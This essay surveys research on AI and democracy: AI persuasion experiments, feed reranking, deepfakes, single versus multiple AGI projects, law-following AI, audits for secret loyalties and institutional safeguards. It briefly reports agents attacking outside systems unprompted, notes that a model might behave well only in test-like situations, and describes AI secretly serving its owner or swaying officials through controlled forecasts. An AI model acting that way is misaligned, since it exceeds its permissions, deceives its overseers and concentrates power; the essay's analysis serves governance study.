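Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in Britain. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Nearly half the people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared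 with a quarter to a third of those who talked to a human.

Speed explains much of the difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. This result covers only text, and door-to-door canvassers may have advantages over strangers in an online chat.

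### From an experiment to an election

The participants were paid to take part, and most conversations in the 2026 study lasted about 15 minutes, which is more time than most voters would give a campaign. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the conversations on policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

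A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a campaign talks to a share r of voters and shifts each of them by e points, average opinion moves by

r × e points

Suppose, for illustration, that AI reaches 5% of voters. Average opinion would move by about 0.6 points immediately after the conversations, but only 0.1 points of that shift would remain months later. A campaign would therefore do best to hold the conversations just before polling day, when its opponents would probably be doing the same. The points measure agreement with a policy, and many people who change their minds about a policy still vote for the same party.

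Studies of support for candidates suggest that established loyalties are harder to shift. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had voters talk with an AI before the 2024 American presidential election. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and an AI arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. Even the smaller American effects could matter in a close election if campaigns could reach enough people. Some campaigns now reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters.

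Persuasion doesn't necessarily increase polarisation. AI can bring voters closer together by changing opponents' minds, though it may push them apart if it tells people they were already right. Neither Hackenburg study measured dislike of the other party. Hackenburg and colleagues are more concerned about power. If rival campaigns all depend on the same few models, the companies supplying them could influence the contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

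### Hostility on social media

Piccardi and colleagues measured affective polarisation among 1,256 American users of X, Elon Musk's social network, during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts. For ten days, it moved those posts down in some users' feeds and up in others'.

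People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this with roughly three years of change in the United States. The experiment is good evidence that the order of posts can affect dislike of the other party, at least for a short time. But the researchers designed the new order themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how much X's normal algorithm divides people.

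Two other experiments compared platforms' ordinary algorithms with feeds that show the newest posts first. Guess and colleagues studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election and found no detectable effect on polarisation after three months. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) used data from 2023 and found that switching X's algorithm on moved users towards more conservative opinions but had no significant effect on affective polarisation. Switching it off had no comparable effect on opinions, perhaps because people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm.

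The findings are compatible. A feed sorted by time can still contain many hostile posts, whereas the extension specifically moved those posts. Earlier experiments by Broockman and colleagues also suggest that making people like the other party more doesn't necessarily make them less forgiving of undemocratic behaviour by their own.

### When AI reduces disagreement or error

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator and tested it in an experiment published in 2024. Small groups of British participants wrote down their opinions on a political question. The AI drafted a statement that it predicted the group would support, then revised it after they criticised it. The project involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. However, the participants had agreed to look for common ground,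 while politicians often gain by avoiding it.

AI might also help people who find formal debate difficult. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which Sharoff argues that public consultations favour those who already know the right vocabulary. AI could explain official documents and help others turn their experience into an argument. Sharoff warns that it could also introduce bias or false information, and clearer submissions help only if officials read them.

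AI can correct false beliefs too. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that people's confidence in a conspiracy theory they believed fell by about 20% after a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, and that the effect lasted at least two months. But in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues found that AI could increase such beliefs about as effectively when told to. Participants in the 2026 persuasion study were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims. Whether AI makes voters better informed therefore depends heavily on who gives it instructions.

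### Deepfakes in recent elections

The wave of convincing fakes that many people expected in the 2024 elections mostly didn't arrive. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan found that half of the 78 political uses of AI they examined weren't intended to deceive. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. Many of the deceptive examples would have been easy to make without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during Britain's 2024 election campaign and no evidence that they changed the result.

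Counting fakes can miss other harms. Politicians may dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. In experiments by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, American politicians gained support by calling a true scandal misinformation. This worked against written reports but not video, though that might change as fakes improve. The 2024 studies are already dated, and they provide little evidence about private conversations with chatbots, which don't produce viral posts that researchers can count.

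### Which governments gain most?

AI has probably helped China's government most, because it has the data, the cameras and a police force that can use them. Russia's use of facial recognition against protesters is well documented, but nobody seems to have measured how many protests it prevented. AI has also extended the reach of the police in established democracies. Some of the most serious documented uses affected people who couldn't vote against the governments responsible, such as immigrants in the United States and Gaza's residents, so elected leaders have less reason to stop.

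There is little comparable research on elected governments that are weakening the checks on their power. Weak democracies' purchases of surveillance AI are worrying, but they don't show whether AI caused their decline or only accompanied it. The evidence on voters comes almost entirely from democracies, mostly Britain and the United States. It shows that AI can change opinions and, for a short time, feelings. American voters disliked the other party long before chatbots were available, and no study has yet shown that AI caused a lasting increase in polarisation.

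## How can AI be governed if the government itself may misuse it?

The measures most likely to prevent AI accidents would also give more control over AI to the government, which may one day be run by people whom supporters of those measures distrust. A licensing agency could stop a company from releasing a model that helps people make a pathogen, but it could also delay a release because the company's chief executive had criticised the president. Inspectors who track advanced chips could discover a secret training run, or find out what the government's opponents are building.

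Some measures are more dangerous than others if a government misuses them. Chip monitoring gives officials information, and licensing lets them forbid certain activities, but a national project would put the AI itself under their control. The difference isn't absolute, because officials could use licences to shut down every developer except a friendly one.

### One project or several?

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any mental task. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how a president might start such a program without nationalising any company. The president could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about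 whether courts and Congress would allow this.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project with several competing ones. Racing one another gives American companies a reason to skimp on testing, and a single project would end that race. But teams inside one project can race too, and regulation could slow competing companies down. Competitors also have reasons to examine one another's models and publicise the faults.

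Merging America's AI projects into one could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling America's computing power might lengthen its lead, and the project could use the extra time to pause for safety work. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a government that had justified the project as a race against China would find it hard to stop near the end. The government could give a single project its best protection against theft, but spies would also try harder to break in.

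The effect of competition on power is clearer. Rival companies employ people who could notice if a competitor's model secretly served its owner, and who have a reason to say so. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models widely, so a monopoly would probably leave everyone else with much weaker AI. A president could also get far more closely involved in one project than in five.

The table extends Forethought's comparison by separating companies under strict regulation from companies that mostly just compete.

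| Arrangement | Accidents and racing | Misuse by the government | Misuse by company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single government project | No race at home, unclear effect on the race with China | Easiest | Possible if they help to run the project |
| Several regulated companies | Depends on the quality of the rules | Possible through selective enforcement | Harder, because officials and rivals are both watching |
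| Several lightly regulated companies | Strongest pressure to cut corners | Hardest at first | Easiest, especially if one company pulls far ahead |

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single AI project would do more harm than good because it could concentrate power dangerously. It calls its paper a rough note and lists several ways the conclusion could be wrong. For example, its researchers may have given too little weight to accidents, since they think the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%.

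An example with invented numbers shows why that estimate matters. Suppose each project has an independent chance a of causing a catastrophic accident. With n projects, the chance of at least one such accident is

1 − (1 − a)^n

If each project has a 4% chance of an accident, three independent projects have an 11.5% chance of at least one, so merging them into one removes 7.5 percentage points of risk. That is worthwhile if merging under a healthy government adds 3 points of risk that somebody uses the project to seize power, but not if backsliding raises the added risk to 15 points. If each project's chance of an accident is only 1%, merging is not worthwhile in either case, because it removes only about 2 points. Merging has less benefit in practice because companies use similar methods, so their accidents would not be independent. Racing might increase the benefit by making each of the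 three projects more dangerous than a single one would be.

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a government project safer, without taking a position on whether to merge the projects. She proposes a board of technical experts that Congress would authorise to block a new training run or any extension of what the AI may do. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

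These are useful protections against a careless project, but a fast channel to the White House doesn't help if the White House is misusing the AI. The board may also be weaker than Hastings-Woodhouse intended, because after the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its members at will.

Forethought suggests a compromise in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would spread the benefits and keep some experts outside the project. But a government monopoly, unlike a competing company, would not need the money from selling its models, so it would share them only as long as its leaders kept the policy.

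### The danger from companies

Voters can't remove company leaders, and at some companies shareholders can't easily do so either. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, controls a majority of the votes at Meta. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the company reinstated him within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the employees decided the outcome. They would have had much less influence if AI had been doing most of their work.

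In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rose Hadshar of Forethought describes how company leaders could come to dominate a country that still held elections. In her scenario, political parties use AI from a few large companies to help choose candidates, and the AI favours people those companies like. Nobody has a job, so voters support whoever offers the best benefits. They are getting richer, so they don't object. A small group of company owners decides foreign policy and where to invest. The scenario assumes much better AI, and Hadshar would not be very worried about such extreme outcomes if AI stopped improving now.

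A national AI project could still leave the public without control. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the American government merges AI development under a council of officials and executives to stay ahead of China. The leading company gets only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that the company wants, the council's models forecast economic collapse and he gives up. The company can sway the council without a majority because it controls the information that the other members rely on.

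Unlike companies, governments can arrest people and send in the army, which is a good reason to fear them more. But the dangers from companies and governments are hard to treat separately. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. The best safeguards would make it harder for either to seize power.

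### AI that refuses illegal orders

One way to limit misuse by either is to change how the AI behaves. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them, at least in sensitive government jobs. They call an agent without this restriction an "AI henchman". It resembles the "bad man" whom the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in 1897, who cares about the law only because of what might happen to him if he breaks it. In symbols, a henchman breaks the law whenever

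B > q × C

Here B is the benefit to the person it works for, q is the chance of getting caught, and C is how much getting caught would hurt that person. Officials often have legal immunity, and a president can pardon people for federal crimes, so C is often small for a government.

Human officials also worry about being punished themselves, which gives them a reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate how AI officials differ with the example of a prisoner who needs daily medicine to protect his eyesight. To punish him for insulting a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him, and the state will probably pay the damages. He can't sue an AI warden, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. The medical staff aren't liable because the note deceived them, and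 in states where the government is also immune, he gets no compensation.

O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar AI agents from sensitive government jobs unless their developers had shown that they reliably follow the law. Courts could also cancel orders that came from AI henchmen. Another idea is to build chips that run only agents with a certificate of good behaviour, but a government could abuse this by withholding certificates from its opponents' AI systems.

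O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of simply keeping AI out of government, because citizens would miss out on better services and regulators may need AI to supervise systems too complicated for people to follow. They also expect the United States to face pressure to keep up with foreign governments that have adopted AI. These objections are weaker against a narrow ban, such as one on AI systems that run prisons.

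Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will follow any set of rules. A model could also learn to behave well only in situations that look like tests. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside computer systems without being told to, so a lack of illegal orders does not ensure lawful behaviour.

AI that obeyed the law perfectly could still do harm, because legislators wrote most laws with people in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions that are harmless when people take them become harmful when AI takes them at much greater speed or scale. For instance, a law that lets a police officer watch a car on a public road might also let an AI system watch every car.

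AI could also apply bad laws more strictly than anyone intended. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* how automation could lead to the enforcement of rules that officials have rarely enforced. Where a ruling party writes unjust laws, people may depend on officials not enforcing them.

### Who decides what is lawful?

Governments rarely admit that they are breaking the law. After the September 2001 attacks, George W. Bush let the National Security Agency intercept some Americans' international communications without the warrants that a 1978 law required. He argued that his wartime powers allowed it, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, agreed.

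In March 2004, new officials in the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that part of the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance programme was unlawful, and the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to approve it. President George W. Bush renewed it anyway, and changed it only after Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and others had prepared to resign. An AI system that followed the office's opinions would have helped with the programme for more than two years, and it could not have pressured Bush by threatening to resign.

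O'Keefe and colleagues consider other ways for AI to work out what the law requires. It could use its own judgement, but it might reach eccentric conclusions and disrupt the legal system by acting on them. It could instead predict how a court would rule, without counting on a bribed judge or a pardon. The AI would then defer to an authority most people already accept, but many legal limits on the executive never come before a court. If the AI followed the president's interpretation, the president would decide whether his own orders were legal. Congress could try to forbid that, but O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether such a law would be constitutional.

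The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission shows how difficult the choice would be. Suppose an AI system had run the commission's personnel office in March 2025. If it followed precedent, it would have kept her on the payroll, because a 1935 ruling protected commissioners. If it predicted the Supreme Court's eventual decision, it would have removed her, and the Court would have proved it right in June 2026. Either way, many Americans would have thought the AI was taking sides.

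Following the law is even harder for an AI when people dispute who the lawful judges are, as they do over Poland's constitutional court. An instruction to follow the law can't settle such a dispute. The AI could stop and refer the question to people, but in a crisis its inaction may help whichever side acts first.

Making AI obey judges would also give presidents even more reason to fill the courts with allies, especially if a single judge could change how every government AI system behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges drawn at random from around the country should be the first to hear cases about these systems. A single friendly judge would then be less useful to a president, but the losing side could still appeal to the Supreme Court, which has only nine members.

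Law-following AI would therefore work best against plainly illegal orders, such as one to arrest lawmakers on their way to a vote. Developers could begin with a short public list of acts that no official may order. A model trained on this list might refuse to carry out a listed act even if the president's lawyers had approved it, but the president could then look for a supplier whose list omits that act.

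### Rules, audits and several suppliers

Published rules on government use of AI would help outsiders recognise misuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that companies can't easily police how officials use their models, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Legislatures often lack the access and expertise to monitor this use themselves. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules on what government may use AI for, including a ban on using it to serve partisan interests.

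A law could require agencies to publish the standing instructions they give their AI, so that nobody could secretly add an order to put the president's wishes first. But a dishonest government could classify the real instructions. Congress might respond by refusing to fund any system whose instructions its staff had not read, although this would work only if the president respected Congress's control of spending, which the administration disputed in 2025.

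Audits for secret loyalties would examine a model, its training data and its training code. Companies would also need security that their own senior executives couldn't bypass. These measures would work better against a disloyal supplier than against a government that misuses AI. A president could choose friendly auditors or exempt classified models. He could also openly order a system to obey him, which an audit for secret loyalties wouldn't detect. Auditors who answered to Congress would be more independent, but they would need security clearances, which the executive branch controls.

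Davidson and colleagues also advise governments to buy critical AI from several independent companies. If one company had built a secret loyalty into its AI, it would then control only some of the army's or civil service's systems. This too protects less well against a president, who could demand the same terms from every company and drop any that refused, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

### Legislators, judges and whistleblowers

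Davidson and colleagues want legislatures to build up technical expertise. Congress used to have its own technology experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. It stopped funding the office in 1995, when a new Republican majority wanted to cut spending and believed that other bodies could do the work. 80,000 Hours suggests giving Congress and auditors access to the most capable AI, even when it is too dangerous to release. With such AI, a committee's staff or a court could search millions of documents for one that an agency did not want noticed.

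However, the legislature's majority often belongs to the president's party, so the opposition would need its own access to AI. In Germany a quarter of the members of parliament can force an inquiry against the majority's wishes, but the minority in the US House of Representatives normally can't issue a subpoena. A law could guarantee the main opposition party the same models as the executive and a fixed amount of computing power. The opposition should be free to choose its own supplier, because the executive could provide a weaker version if it supplied the AI. Every extra group with access also gives spies another target, which is a serious risk with the most dangerous systems.

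Employees may be the first to notice misuse. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting staff on a government project raise safety concerns through a representative who would keep their names secret, and requiring the project to resolve each dispute rather than just record it. She also suggests protecting people who reasonably believe that speaking out will make a catastrophe less likely. One existing law requires evidence of a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to provide for a risk nobody has seen before.

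Whistleblowers also need somebody to enforce their rights. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, citing changing priorities. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and specific reasons. She didn't reinstate them, because he could have dismissed them again with proper notice. Trump also dismissed the head of the office that protects federal whistleblowers, arguing that a president must control officials who use executive power.

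Employees who want to report the president need a protected way to reach Congress, because an office that the president controls is little help to them. For secrets they can't lawfully give to the press, Congress may be their only option. AI could also reduce the number of possible whistleblowers by replacing staff. Hadshar worries that there may be no good system for AI to report wrongdoing itself. Such a system would be hard to design, since a model could misinterpret evidence and accuse innocent people.

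### States and foreign governments

A US president can't dismiss a state governor or a European regulator. California's 2025 law requires large developers to report serious incidents to a state agency and protects employees who report grave dangers. The European Commission can fine companies that make general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models. If the US federal government stopped scrutinising AI, these bodies could still learn a lot about what the models can do. 80,000 Hours also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that more countries could run advanced AI.

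Overlapping rules are expensive for companies, which is a fair argument for a single national standard. But that standard could replace most state rules while leaving state reporting and whistleblower laws in force. Those laws matter most when the federal government doesn't want to know about a problem or has caused it.

Bodies outside the federal government have limited reach. They mostly see commercial models rather than military ones, and Congress can override state laws. Trump has also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he says discriminate against American companies, which may make foreign regulators more cautious. But no single official can shut all these bodies down, and they answer to different voters. For people who distrust the federal government, they are probably the most dependable safeguard, although they are better at exposing misuse than at stopping it.

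### Is defending democracy work on AI risk?

Nearly all these safeguards eventually need a court, a legislature or voters willing to act. If these fail, even a well-designed audit or reporting rule may achieve nothing. Some people conclude that defending democratic institutions reduces AI risk, and that people who worry about AI should do more of it.

The case rests mainly on how much is at stake. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. Almost everyone would lose their say over the future, perhaps permanently if AI made strikes and uprisings useless. Even well-meaning rulers could make their own moral mistakes permanent, and 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the Victorians had been able to do so. Democratic institutions also help with other AI risks, because a country that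 can replace its leaders can more easily correct a bad safety policy.

Some people might accept more concentrated power in return for protection from other dangers. If only one developer had powerful AI, it would have no competitor to race against, and fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons. 80,000 Hours replies that the struggle to become the sole developer could make rivals reckless, and that regulation and international agreements can address the same dangers. This reply is persuasive only if those rules and agreements are in place in time.

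Democracy work is also a crowded field. Candidates and outside groups spent about $15 billion on the American federal elections of 2024 alone. By contrast, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration in September 2025, and of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. A common assumption is that each doubling of the money spent on a problem achieves about the same amount. An extra dollar then achieves roughly

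S / F

where S is how much each doubling achieves and F is the money already spent. If S were the same for both causes, an extra dollar would go nearly 4,000 times as far on AI-enabled power concentration. The comparison is crude, partly because the $4 million leaves out private funding, but it would take very large errors to reverse the result. It suggests that people worried about AI should leave ordinary campaigning to others. They could do more by working on problems that few democracy groups understand, such as the rules for government AI or the training of congressional staff.

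It is less clear whether such work would succeed. Experiments that made Americans warmer towards the other party did not strengthen their support for democratic norms, and legislatures may take years to build expertise while AI changes in months. 80,000 Hours thinks that, for now, most people should bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because clumsy efforts could backfire. Detailed accounts of how to seize power might inspire someone to try, and rivals who suspect each other of planning to do so may try to act first. Alignment audits are a safer choice, since they can reveal both AI with dangerous goals of its own and AI that somebody has tampered with.

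The best reason for AI safety groups to be cautious about campaigning against democratic backsliding may be the risk of making AI safety a partisan cause. Most Republican voters want more regulation of AI, and even a united Democratic majority in the new Senate will need Republican votes to pass most bills. Many Republicans would see such a campaign as an attack on Trump and might stop trusting the groups' technical warnings, and the White House might stop consulting the groups. But groups that never criticised the government's own use of AI would be neglecting one of the main risks.

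Supporting limits on government AI that would apply to presidents of both parties could reduce the problem. Republicans have their own reasons to want such limits. Many objected when Biden's officials, citing public health, pressed social media companies to remove posts about Covid. AI could make such pressure much easier to apply.

Delaying when a law takes effect could also make it easier to pass. When Congress proposed limiting presidents to two terms in 1947, it exempted the sitting president, Harry Truman. Limits on government AI could likewise begin on 20 January 2029, when the next presidential term starts. Neither party knows who will be president then, and Trump would have less reason to veto rules that didn't apply to him. But the government could use AI without those limits for another two years, and by then it might have systems that a new law could not easily remove.
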